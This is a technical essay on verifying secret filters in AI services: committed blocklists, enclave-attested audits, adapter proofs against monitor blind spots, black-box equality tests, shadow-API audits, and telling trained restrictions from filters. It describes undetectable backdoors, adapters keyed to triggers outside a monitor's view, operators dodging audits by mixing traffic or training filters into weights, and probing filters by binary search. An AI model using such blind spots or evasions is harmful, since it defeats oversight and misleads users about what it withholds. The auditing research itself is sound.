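The proof works only if the list is sorted. Otherwise, the operator could hide 590 in second place and still show her 518 and 733 side by side. The operator therefore has to prove once, in zero knowledge or to an inspector, that the whole list is sorted. Revealing the two neighbours also leaks information, since anyone can hash likely phrases and see whether one gives 518. To prevent this, the operator can use a hash that depends on a secret key and prove each time that it used the key correctly.

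A question can be blocked even if a particular phrase in it is not on the list. For example, "viral entry" may be absent while "viral" is listed. If the filter looks for listed phrases of up to three words, a 12-word question contains 33 candidates (12 single words, 11 pairs and 10 triples). With 33 absence proofs, the student could establish that something other than the list caused the block. This assumes that the filter uses the committed list, which public attested code can guarantee by checking the list against the root when it loads.

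### What 3,000 test prompts can show about a classifier

A learned classifier consists of weights and a threshold, with no entries to sort. The operator can commit to both and prove the classifier's verdict on any chosen prompt, but nobody can test every possible question about viruses.

An auditor can instead test a sample. Say she draws 3,000 prompts at random from questions that biology students ask, all of which the published policy allows, and the committed classifier blocks none of them. If the true rate of wrongful blocks were p, the chance of this result would be

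(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.1 percent, so she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. If she had found three wrongful blocks, the limit would be about 0.26 percent.

A limit of 0.1 percent is loose, because the filters that worry people can affect a smaller share of traffic. The original measure on Fable 5 affected 0.03 percent, and a random sample of 3,000 requests would miss a measure that rare about 41 percent of the time. The auditor would need about 10,000 clean results to lower her limit to 0.03 percent.

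The result also applies only to prompts of the kind she sampled. A classifier that blocks every mention of one company's name would pass if no biology student mentioned the company. The operator must commit to the classifier before seeing the prompts, because otherwise it could train the classifier to let those 3,000 through.

The commitment gives this test one large advantage over sending prompts to a live service. The operator can't retune the classifier later without changing the commitment, so the result stays valid as long as users can confirm that the same classifier is running.

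### Tests inside a protected machine

Producing 3,000 zero-knowledge proofs for a large classifier would take a lot of computing. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) instead run the whole test inside a TEE. They designed the method for language models, but it suits a secret classifier equally well.

The auditor and the model's owner each check the TEE's signed statement. The auditor then sends the TEE the encrypted test program and questions, and the owner sends the encrypted model. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps untrusted code from interfering with the rest of the program, and releases a single overall score. It signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the signed result in a public log. The auditor never sees the model, and the owner can't prepare the model for the questions because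 it never sees them.

When the model later serves users, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, then signs each answer together with the prompt, the hash and the score. A user can therefore confirm that the model answering her is the one that passed the audit. If a filter were audited instead, she could confirm that the filter in use is the one that passed.

The prototype was slow because it ran on CPUs in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens a second with a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a GPU outside an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Most of that ratio comes from using CPUs instead of a GPU, since the same number of CPU cores without an enclave cost $2.61, about 22 times the GPU price. At these speeds, generating 3,000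 test answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly two days but cost only about $17. A classifier that returns just a score would need far less time and money.

Schnabl and colleagues' enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they had the enclave compress it and sign a statement linking the two versions. Users would then have to accept a test of the compressed version as a good approximation of a test of the full one. That may be reasonable for a general knowledge score, but near a filter's threshold, a small change in the classifier's score could make the full version block questions that the compressed one let through.

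*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow processors by pairing an Intel TEE with a confidential NVIDIA H100 GPU. The system signs statements about more stages of a model's development and use, including how its owner prepared the data, trained or fine-tuned the model, tested it and used it to answer a question. Each statement contains hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier can use these to link the statements, for example to trace an answer back to a particular adapter and the dataset used to fine-tune it.

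Training data is often too large for the protected memory and stays on a disk that the operator controls. The operator could swap a record there after the TEE had hashed the file, so PAL\*M hashes each record as it is read for training. Because records are read in random order, the system multiplies the hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order. With hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime 11, the product is always 105 and the remainder is 6. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the operator can't substitute one record for another without detection.

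The table gives the times Chantasantitam and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B, with the test and training data held in protected memory.

| Task | Protected machine alone | With PAL\*M's statements |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| Chat session of 50 questions | 227 s | 256 s |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.73 min | 7.93 min |
| Fine-tuning | 268.3 min | 268.8 min |

Nearly all the extra time for a single answer goes into hashing the model, which takes about 27 seconds. A service could hash the model once, keep it in protected memory, and spread that time over many answers, as the chat session does. Like the chip makers' own guarantees, the design does not cover physical attacks on the hardware.

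For hidden filters, these systems are most useful for showing that a test result belongs to the model or classifier now in service. They don't improve the test itself. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 500 prompts, the number Schnabl and colleagues used for each benchmark, the attested score would only limit the rate of wrongful blocks to about 0.6 percent.

### A structural proof about a secret adapter

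Sampling can always miss a rare trigger, so it would be better to prove something about the weights that holds for every input. *ServeGuard* (Dahlem and Vieira, 2026) does this for one property of an adapter. In its setting, somebody adds a partly secret adapter to a public model, and a monitor checks the model's activations for signs of trouble.

A monitor of this kind computes a fixed set of weighted sums, and some changes to the activations leave those sums unchanged. On GPT-2, the example monitor cannot detect changes in 640 of the 768 independent directions in which the activations can vary. An adapter could respond to a signal in those directions, and nothing computed from the monitor's readings would reveal it.

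Inspecting an adapter's weights doesn't reveal whether it is such an adapter, because honest adapters use the blind directions too. An ordinary trained adapter had 88 percent of its weight, measured by size, in those directions, and a random one had 91 percent. Dahlem and Vieira therefore require the publisher to build an adapter that can't read the blind directions at all, and to prove it.

The adapter is a product of two small tables of numbers. The read factor A picks out information from the activations, and the write factor B turns it into a change in the model. If M is the table that defines the monitor, the publisher must be able to write A as

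A = CM

for some secret table C. The adapter then receives only what the monitor receives. For example, suppose there are three activations and the monitor sees the first two. An adapter that reads 2x₁ − x₂ satisfies the rule. One that reads 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₃ does not, because no combination of the monitor's readings contains x₃.

The publisher commits to A and C, and a hash of the commitment and other public data then determines ten random test vectors. For each vector r, the publisher proves in zero knowledge that (A − CM)r = 0. An adapter that breaks the rule has about a 1 in 2¹³⁰ chance of passing all ten tests. For one layer of a GPT-2 adapter, the proof took 6.4 seconds, or 48 with the full hidden commitment, and checking took a fraction of a second. A package covering all 12 layers took 555 seconds to prove and 4.1 seconds to check.

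The restriction hardly affected ordinary training. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, adapters that could read only a quarter of the directions kept 98 to 99 percent of the improvement that unrestricted adapters achieved on an instruction-following task.

This strong guarantee covers a narrow property and would not rule out a filter. In one of Dahlem and Vieira's demonstrations, an adapter passed every check yet changed the model's output seven times as much for a chosen trigger prompt as for other prompts. It had read the trigger from directions the monitor could observe. An operator could use the same approach to build an adapter that weakens answers about viruses. The proof also requires a public base model, and the write factor is published, so a company that sells access to a closed model couldn't use the method as it stands.

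### Marking every changed answer

Showing when a secret filter acts may be easier than proving what it will do. A public program could run the filter inside a TEE and mark every answer the filter changes. Users would know when the filter had changed their answers, while the operator kept the rules secret.

In outline, the public program would get a draft answer r from the model and pass it, with the question x, to the secret filter. The filter would run in a sandbox with no network connection, no storage and no access to the signing key. It would return a text r′, which might be identical to r. The public program would then compare the two texts, set the mark to "changed" if they differed in even one character and to "unchanged" if they didn't, and sign

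Hash(x), Hash(r′), mark, Hash(filter)

The secret filter can return any text, but the mark depends only on whether it changes the answer. Outsiders can therefore rely on the mark without understanding the filter, as long as they check that the public program always makes the comparison and that no other route leads from the model to the user. Schnabl and colleagues already have a TEE sign each answer together with hashes of the model and the prompt, so adding the mark would be a fairly small change.

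Public code can still contain mistakes. The Heartbleed flaw remained for two years in widely used encryption software that anybody could read. But a program that does little more than compare two texts is short enough for its developers to prove mathematically that it sets the mark correctly on every input.

Comparing drafts doesn't catch interventions made before the model writes the draft. If a secret rule adds a line to the prompt or switches on a steering vector, the model writes a weak draft, the filter doesn't change it, and the answer is accurately marked "unchanged". To cover these cases, the public program has to carry out the interventions itself. A secret classifier could return one of a few codes, such as "pass", "block", "fall back" or "steer", and the public program would act on the code and mark the answer accordingly. This is probably the better design for output filters too,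 because a classifier that can return only a code can't rewrite the answer.

If the student's answer about the virus is marked "unchanged", she knows that no secret rule in this program altered it, and she can attribute a thin answer to the model or her question. If it is marked "changed", she can ask elsewhere. At an organisation where the original Fable 5 measure affected 3 percent of requests, an engineer would have seen a "changed" mark after about 33 requests on average. Anthropic's visible fallback also gives notice of each use, but the notice comes from software that only Anthropic can inspect.

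Like an AEX receipt, the mark wouldn't show how much was missing, but the public program could add a count of the characters the filter removed. The student's software would still have to check the signed hashes. A limit trained into the model's weights would never produce a mark, because no separate step would have changed the output.

### What the marks reveal about the rules

The marks, like any visible notice, would help attackers probe the filter. If one sentence in a 20-sentence request triggers the mark, an attacker can find that sentence in at most five further requests by repeatedly halving the text. If the filter blocks prompts containing one secret word out of 10,000, an attacker can find the word in 14 requests by halving the vocabulary in the same way. Finding 100 secret words would take roughly 1,400 requests.

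Delaying the marks by a day would slow this search but not stop it. The attacker can number the 10,000 words in binary, which takes 14 digits, and prepare one prompt for each digit, containing every word whose number has a 1 in that place. The attacker can send all 14 prompts at once, and the marks will reveal the secret word's number when they arrive. The delay would also hurt the honest engineer, who might spend the day debugging code that the filter had weakened.

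A learned classifier is harder to copy because each request reveals at most one yes-or-no answer about a very large set of weights. But an attacker can succeed without a copy by finding one wording that passes. If one rewording in 20 passes, he will need about 20 attempts on average. Limiting flagged requests per account would make this harder, though he could open more accounts.

How much a signed mark helps attackers depends on how the filter already behaves. If it openly refuses, attackers can already see each block, so they learn almost nothing new from the mark. They learn much more if the filter silently weakens answers, because they couldn't previously be sure when it had acted. That is also the kind of filter honest users most need to know about. An operator could reasonably keep the rules secret and accept some extra evasion, but it can't promise users a reliable notice while denying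 it to attackers.

### Inspection under confidentiality

An operator could also show its rules to a regulator or independent auditor who promises not to publish them. Unlike all the cryptographic methods, this lets a person judge whether a rule is reasonable. A zero-knowledge proof would confirm only that the company had followed an instruction such as "give vague answers about chip design", whereas an inspector who found that instruction could ask who wrote it and why, and compare the reply with what the company tells customers.

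If the filter is a learned classifier, the inspector would learn almost nothing from reading its weights, and more from the written policy behind it, the labelled examples and the records of changes to the threshold. With direct access, she could also run far more test prompts than an ordinary customer and see each prompt's score as well as its verdict, which would reveal prompts that only narrowly passed.

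Dahlem and Vieira object that an audit under a non-disclosure agreement only shifts trust to the auditor. The public must trust that she is competent and independent, even though the operator often pays her. She may also see only what the operator chooses to show. According to Schnabl and colleagues, current AI audits rely on contracts or manual processes, and restricted access to models makes verification difficult. An inspector is in a much stronger position if she can demand documents and access to the running service without the operator's consent.

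An inspector might read one set of rules while the service runs another, or the operator might change the rules after she leaves. A cryptographic commitment mostly solves this problem. The inspector hashes the rules she has read and publishes a signed statement such as "the rules with this hash block only the four subjects the company lists". The attested program sends the hash of the rules it is running with every answer, and the user's software compares the two hashes. If the operator changes the rules, the hash changes, and users can see that nobody has yet inspected the new version.

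Under this arrangement, the user relies on the inspector to describe the secret rules and on the hardware maker to confirm that the service uses them. Using two inspectors with opposing interests, such as a biosecurity agency and a civil liberties group, would make a false description less likely, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely. The main practical difficulty would be frequent changes to the filter. A company that updates its filter daily to keep up with attackers would have to either wait for each inspection or run uninspected rules much of the time.

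## Testing a deployed model from outside

Outside testing requires only an account with access to the deployed model, unlike inspection, attestation and proofs. If the tester also has a reference model (a copy known to be free of the suspected intervention), she can send the same prompts to both models and check whether their answers differ by more than chance.

A tester can't just compare one answer with another, because a model picks its tokens partly at random. Removing the randomness doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running two open models, with every copy set to pick the most likely token each time. The services' answers never exactly matched those from their local copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Testers therefore compare collections of answers.

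### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the reference answers the student's question with "viruses bind receptors" and "viruses bind proteins", while the service answers "viruses enter somehow" and "viruses enter gradually". The two reference answers agree in two places, and so do the two service answers. Any reference answer agrees with any service answer in only one place. The test combines these averages:

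D = (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the service) − 2 × (agreement between them)

This gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both pairs came from the same model, D would be about zero on average. To judge whether D is large enough to matter, the tester can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recalculate D and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a D as large as the original, she concludes that the service differs from the reference.

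Four answers are far too few to detect an altered model reliably. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage of Wikipedia text, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared. In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory.

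They also fine-tuned a model on computer code, and the test detected the change more than half the time using only the Wikipedia prompts. Training on one subject can evidently change a model's output on others. That would help a tester find a restriction built into the model that serves everyone, but not one in an adapter that the server applies only to flagged requests.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) offering Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The result doesn't show what the companies had changed or whether the changes were deliberate.

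### One answer to each prompt

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the service only once, because an operator might notice a customer who asks the same question repeatedly. They take the prompts from real conversations so that the queries look ordinary.

The tester sends 100 prompts to the service and has her own copy of the model answer each one 100 times. She scores every answer by how far down her copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to fall. If the service's answer to a prompt scores higher than 37 of the 100 local answers, its percentile is about 0.37. When both sides run the same model with the same settings, the 100 percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the two sides differ.

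Zhu and colleagues also tried hidden system prompts, a real example of an undisclosed intervention. They added prompts that tell a model to ignore its safety rules, and varied the share of requests affected from none to all. The test detected the prompts 86 to 90 percent of the time, averaged over that range. But these prompts change how a model responds on almost any subject, while a line asking for brief answers about viruses would leave most of the 100 conversations unchanged.

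Smaller changes were harder to detect. The average detection rate was between 39 and 64 percent for models stored with 4 bits per weight, and 13 percent or less for 8-bit versions.

A test can also flag a trivial difference. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the token-matching test of Gao and colleagues flagged the service every time. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged it 21 percent of the time.

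*DiFR* (2025) contrasts both tests with methods in which the tester and the service share a random seed. Without the seed, a tester can judge only whether a batch of answers fits the reference, so a few altered answers can go unnoticed among many unaltered ones.

### Mixed traffic and honest differences

Cai and colleagues showed how easily an operator can exploit this. They mixed answers from 8-bit versions of two large Llama models with answers from the originals. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the token-matching test flagged the mixture about 5 percent of the time, as often as it would flag an honest service. The original measure on Fable 5 affected far less than a fifth of traffic, a share more than 600 times smaller.

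Other methods did no better against quantisation. Classifiers trained to tell the 8-bit model's text from the original's were right about half the time, as if they had guessed. Benchmark scores barely changed. An operator can also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Honest services cause the opposite problem, because they differ in ways they rarely document. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. The tester scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, then picks the one temperature (a setting for how random the choices are) that best cancels any shift in the scores shared by the whole batch. She counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected score under that model, and compares this count with the highest count that a range of legitimate settings would normally produce.

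API-TAIL's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent on 26 endpoints that appeared honest. In audits of 200 requests, with 10 percent sent to the main substitute model, it detected the substitution 33 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the kind of request. With 5 percent sent to the substitute, the range was 9 to 95 percent. The tests of Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, adapted to tolerate the same legitimate settings, detected no substitution when 10 percent of requests were substituted. API-TAIL almost never detected one deployment of the previous version of the same model when users' ordinary settings applied.

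The list of legitimate settings includes default system prompts that operators don't document. This is sensible in a test for cheap substitutes, where a harmless prompt shouldn't count as fraud, but undisclosed prompts are among the things a user looking for hidden interventions wants to find. A stricter test would have to treat them as suspicious and accept more false alarms, unless operators published their settings.

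### The audit of shadow services

The best evidence that services depart from what they advertise comes from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known closed models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. They identified 17 such services, which 187 academic papers had used. They tested three in depth between September and December 2025, so the results below don't cover the other 14.

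Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints, eight from each of the three services. They sent each endpoint questions designed to bring out a model's habits and compared the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a different model from the one advertised. Two of the services advertised GPT-5, but their answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but their answers differed unusually from those of the official version.

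This method is fairly reliable but not conclusive. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest endpoints and missed 5 percent of the substitutes. The token-matching test wrongly flagged 4.67 percent and missed 18.67 percent.

The largest gap in performance came from three shadow services that passed the identity check as Gemini-2.5-flash. The official model answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while the three services answered about 37 percent correctly. The widest gap was 47.21 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or turned off to save money. If so, their customers, much like Fable 5's users in June, got worse answers from the right model.

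Some of the differences looked like extra caution. Under one method for tricking models into harmful answers, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the shadow versions scored about 0.67. A reseller's filter could produce the lower score, but so could a model that was worse at following the trick.

Checking a reseller has since become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that repeatedly asks a service to pick a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they give most often. An audit takes 250 requests across five such questions, and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models they priced. It detected most full substitutions among 16 models, including closed ones. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a substituted model from an added prompt or tool,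 and that a reseller could recognise the questions and answer them with the advertised model. It would also be a poor way to look for a topic filter, since asking for a colour wouldn't trigger a filter on viruses.

### How many requests a rare intervention takes

Suppose a hidden measure affects 0.03 percent of a service's traffic, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5. If a tester sends 200 random requests, the usual size of an API-TAIL audit, there is a 94 percent chance that the measure affects none of them. She needs about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance that it affects at least one, by the same arithmetic as for a secret classifier.

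She then has to recognise the altered answers. She should expect about three in 10,000. If her method wrongly flags one unaltered answer in 100, those three will be mixed in with about 100 false alarms.

Even this assumes that the measure applies to the tester's account. Anthropic expected its measure to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If the measure affected exactly 0.1 percent, a tester would need accounts at about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations for a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected organisation.

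It is much more efficient to guess the subject. Suppose she suspects that a service weakens its help with training code, so she gives programming tasks of that kind to both the service and a reference model. For illustration, say that the reference solves 80 percent of them and the service 70 percent. The number of tasks she needs on each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

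The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives her an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks:

| Reference solves | Service solves | Tasks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | About 80 |
| 80% | 70% | About 290 |
| 80% | 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% | 79% | About 25,600 |

An operator can make detection harder by weakening fewer answers. If it weakens its answers to only half of the tester's tasks, the average score falls to 75 percent instead of 70, and the tester needs nearly four times as many tasks to detect the drop.

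Giving the reference and the service the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because hard tasks then count equally against both. Suppose that only the reference succeeds on 15 percent of the tasks, and only the service succeeds on 5 percent. The difference is still 10 points, but about 155 shared tasks would be enough to detect it.

Her guess about the subject may also be wrong. If she tests 20 subjects with the 5 percent limit for each, she has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if the service is honest. Keeping the overall risk near 5 percent takes about 550 separate tasks per subject on each side, or 11,000 in total. A research group could run that many, but few individual users would. The tests would still miss a measure on any subject outside those 20.

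### A reference for a closed model

All these calculations assume that she has a reference. For Llama, she can download the weights and run them herself. The weights of Claude and GPT models are secret, so she can only query copies that the developer or its partners serve. Miao and colleagues therefore use the developer's own endpoint as the reference, which works well for catching a dishonest reseller. But if the developer has added a hidden filter, it may also affect the reference answers, in which case the test will find no difference.

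She could instead compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this use of their test, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a cheaper method for the same purpose. This comparison could reveal a filter that the operator adds after releasing the model. The measure on Fable 5 was in place from the day of release, so there was no earlier version to compare with. Two customers could also send the same prompts and compare results. This might expose a filter that applies only to certain accounts, but not one that applies to everyone's questions about viruses.

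Zhang and colleagues call on developers to offer lightweight official endpoints for checking a model's identity. If such an endpoint ran in a TEE, it could also serve as a reference for detecting hidden filters. The operator would load its secret weights into a public, attested program with no filter, steering or hidden prompt. Guan's receipts could tie each reference answer to its question, so a tester could show the pair to someone else. The operator could leave its ordinary service unchanged and run a small attested one beside it.

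An unfiltered endpoint would also answer questions about making weapons, so the operator could reasonably limit it to vetted testers. A safer reference endpoint would keep the disclosed classifiers. It would then block whatever the operator openly blocks, and any further difference from the ordinary service would suggest undisclosed withholding, which the behaviour claim rules out. The operator would have to publish the settings of both endpoints and update them together, or harmless differences would cause false alarms.

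Such an endpoint would be most useful to ordinary customers for checking answers they had already received. An engineer who got oddly poor training code could send the same request to the reference ten times and see whether it usually did better. The operator couldn't evade her check by recognising a test, because when it answered her original request, neither of them knew she would check the answer. One poor answer would prove little, but a few hundred engineers who pooled their comparisons would have a sample of the size in the table, drawn from the accounts and subjects that matter to them.

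A limit trained into the weights would escape this comparison too, because both endpoints would give the engineer the same mediocre answer.

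## Telling a hidden filter from ordinary safety training

An operator that wants to keep a filter without listing it can train the model to imitate it. Call the model M and the filter F. For a question x, the model writes a draft, M(x), and the filter passes or replaces it, so the user sees

G(x) = F(x, M(x))

F is a separate program, but M and F together act as one function from questions to answers, and language models are good at learning such functions from examples. The operator runs a large set of questions through M and F, records the results, and trains M further on them. This produces a model, M′, that answers roughly as M and F did together, so the operator can delete F.

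The student would get the same thin reply to her question about the virus. But a TEE could now truthfully attest that the service runs no filter, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed weights produced every token. The component claim would be true, although the service would withhold about as much as before.

Ordinary safety training works in much the same way. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against picturing it as a removable filter on a neutral core. No weight is labelled "safety" or "commercial interest". M′ differs from any other safety-trained model only in the rule its developer taught it and whether the developer disclosed it.

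A user who gets an odd refusal may want to know whether a separate program or the model's weights caused it. If the weights did, she may also want to know whether the refusal came from the training the developer describes.

### How closely training can copy a filter

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) carried out a small version of this copying in *R1dacted*. They studied DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On many Chinese political subjects, R1 skips its usual reasoning and gives a stock answer favourable to China or, less often, refuses. To see how easily another model could pick this up, they trained a model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 ordinary examples plus up to 30 questions about Taiwan with R1's stock answers.

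After training on all 30 Taiwan examples, the model withheld a proper answer to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It solved 81.2 percent of a set of maths problems, compared with 84.6 percent for a model given the same training without those examples, and scored slightly higher than that model on a science test. With only ten examples, it withheld a proper answer 82 percent of the time, or 98.5 percent when all ten used the same refusal sentence.

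The copy was less exact than a simple program would have been. It answered nine of the questions properly, withheld answers on other Chinese political subjects, and skipped its reasoning on some questions about biology, chemistry and physics. A filter that looked for the word "Taiwan" would not have affected questions without that word. Such imprecision suggests that a restriction is in the weights, although a learned classifier can also make mistakes on related subjects.

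R1's own restrictions vary by language. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English questions on which R1 withheld an answer, then translated them. R1 withheld answers to 99.6 percent of the Chinese versions, 81.3 percent of the Korean and 61.2 percent of the Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest the gaps may reflect how much attention each language got in training, but a filter with a badly translated word list could produce the same pattern.

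A filter can also use information that the model never receives. For example, F can look up the customer's account and weaken answers for one rival company. M′ can respond only to the text in its input, so the operator would have to add something to the prompt that indicates the company.

A trained restriction is also slower to change than a filter. An operator can add a subject to a filter's list in minutes, but adding it to M′ takes further training, and every new version has a new hash. Users who compared hashes would notice if a service kept changing its weights to follow the news. An operator could reduce the delay by training only an adapter. Still, training hides a stable restriction on a whole subject, such as viruses or chip design, much better than one that targets particular customers or changes daily.

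### Behaviour that inspection cannot find

Studying the weights of M′ may not be enough to find the restriction, even for an inspector with full access. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this can be impossible for some hidden behaviours. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few digits of any application so that the program approves it.

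They proved two results, which rest on different assumptions. The first applies when the bank can only send applications to the program and see its decisions. In that case, the company can hide such a backdoor in any model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one application on which the altered program and the original disagree. This result assumes only that nobody can forge a digital signature.

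If the bank also has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, Random Fourier Features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as finding faint patterns planted in random data, are too hard for any practical computer to solve. The company can use exactly the data and method the bank prescribed and tamper only with the random numbers that start the training.

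A hidden topic filter can still be detected despite these results. The backdoor stays hidden because ordinary applications almost never trigger it, but a filter on viruses has to act on ordinary questions about viruses. Anyone can find it by asking such questions and comparing the answers with a good reference. A filter that no ordinary question triggered would escape this test, but it would also withhold nothing from ordinary users.

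The results matter more for an operator that controls both the model and the gateway. The gateway could add a secret mark to requests from one company's engineers, and the model could be trained to give weaker answers to marked requests. No practical amount of testing without the mark would reveal this, and inspecting the weights might not either. However, a signed hash of the request would show that the gateway had changed it.

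An inspector who finds no hidden behaviour in a set of weights can't guarantee that there is none. Dahlem and Vieira concluded the same about adapters.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a developer who can install a hidden rule only by training on labelled examples is limited to rules that can be learned from such examples. An investigator who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the developer used can therefore learn the rule too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Both the models and the investigator learned a rule that depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the rule depended on a random key that was as hard to recover as a known cryptographic secret.

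A rule such as "be vague about viruses" is easy to learn, so Kaneko's result suggests that an investigator could work it out from enough questions and answers. But she would first need examples of the withholding, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a rule from detecting that one exists. The result also doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly, without using examples. Even with a perfect reconstruction, the investigator would know what the model withholds but not who decided on it or why.

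### Stock refusals, vanishing answers and timing

Outside observers can still look for signs that a separate program intervened. A refusal that uses exactly the same words every time could be a fixed message written by a programmer, but training can also produce one. R1's weights contain a stock refusal, which begins "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", and the experiment with ten Taiwan examples shows how quickly a model can learn such a sentence. Varied refusals don't rule out a filter either, because a filter can use a small language model to write them.

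Text that disappears from the screen is much better evidence of a filter. A language model only adds tokens to what it has written, so other software must have removed a paragraph that the student has already read. Lin describes this in DeepSeek's official app, where filters on the server interrupt or overwrite answers. The published weights also have their own restrictions. A fault in the app or the connection could also make text disappear, but repeating the request can help rule that out. An answer that stops early is harder to interpret, because the model itself may have ended it.

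Timing can reveal a filter that blocks requests before the model runs, but it can also mislead. Suppose a model normally reasons for 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second, so its answers begin after ten seconds. If its refusals begin after half a second, the student might conclude that a filter blocked her question before it reached the model. With R1, she could easily be wrong, because R1 skips its reasoning on restricted subjects and can start its stock answer almost at once. Server load can also change the delay by seconds.

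Missing reasoning is also an unreliable sign of a hidden filter. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined a balanced set of 300 responses from R1, including both refusals and non-refusals. Reasoning was missing from 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the responses without reasoning were refusals. If half of the set were refusals, about 96 of the other 150 responses also lacked reasoning. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions. When the researchers forced R1 to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so skipping reasoning doesn't seem to cause many refusals.

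Sometimes a model's answer leaves out part of its visible reasoning. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 politically sensitive topics. On nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive keywords than the answer did. Either training or a program that deletes sentences from the final answer could cause this. The difference could also be innocent, because reasoning often explores points that a shorter answer has no room for. A fairer test would compare the loss of keywords on sensitive topics with the loss on harmless topics, using answers of similar length.

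An inspector who can read a model's activations can also look for refusal there. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusals in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the activations. Removing it stopped most refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. But in 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found that several independent directions can control refusal.

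These directions could help the inspector decide whether the model or a later program refused. If the activations point strongly towards refusal as the model begins its reply, the model probably refused. If they don't, but the user still sees a refusal, a later step is a likelier cause. However, a trained restriction on chip design could use the same directions as an ordinary refusal to explain how to build a bomb. In that case, the activations would look the same for a disclosed rule and an undisclosed one.

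### Comparing open weights with the official service

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model locally and compare it with the official service. If the local copy answers a question that the service refuses, the cause probably lies outside the weights. If both refuse, the weights alone can explain the refusal. A difference can also have a harmless cause, such as a newer version or a different system prompt on the service, but testers can rule out many of these by matching the settings.

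Comparing R1 in the official app with privately run copies suggests that both filtering and safety training restrict its answers. The app removes some answers, but Naseh and colleagues found that the restrictions persist when people run the model privately. Removing every filter from DeepSeek's servers would therefore leave many of the restrictions in place.

To separate these restrictions from ordinary safety refusals, Naseh and colleagues compared R1 with models from other developers. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese subjects, largely because the requests were harmful whatever the country. For their own collection, they removed any prompt that any of three other models flagged as unsafe, then tested DeepSeek's related models on the rest.

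| Model | Relation to R1 | Share of the 10,030 questions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | — | 100%, because R1's responses decided which questions to include |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six distilled models | Smaller models that DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 samples | 0.15 to 0.30% |
| R1-1776 | R1 after further training by the company Perplexity to remove the restrictions | 0% |

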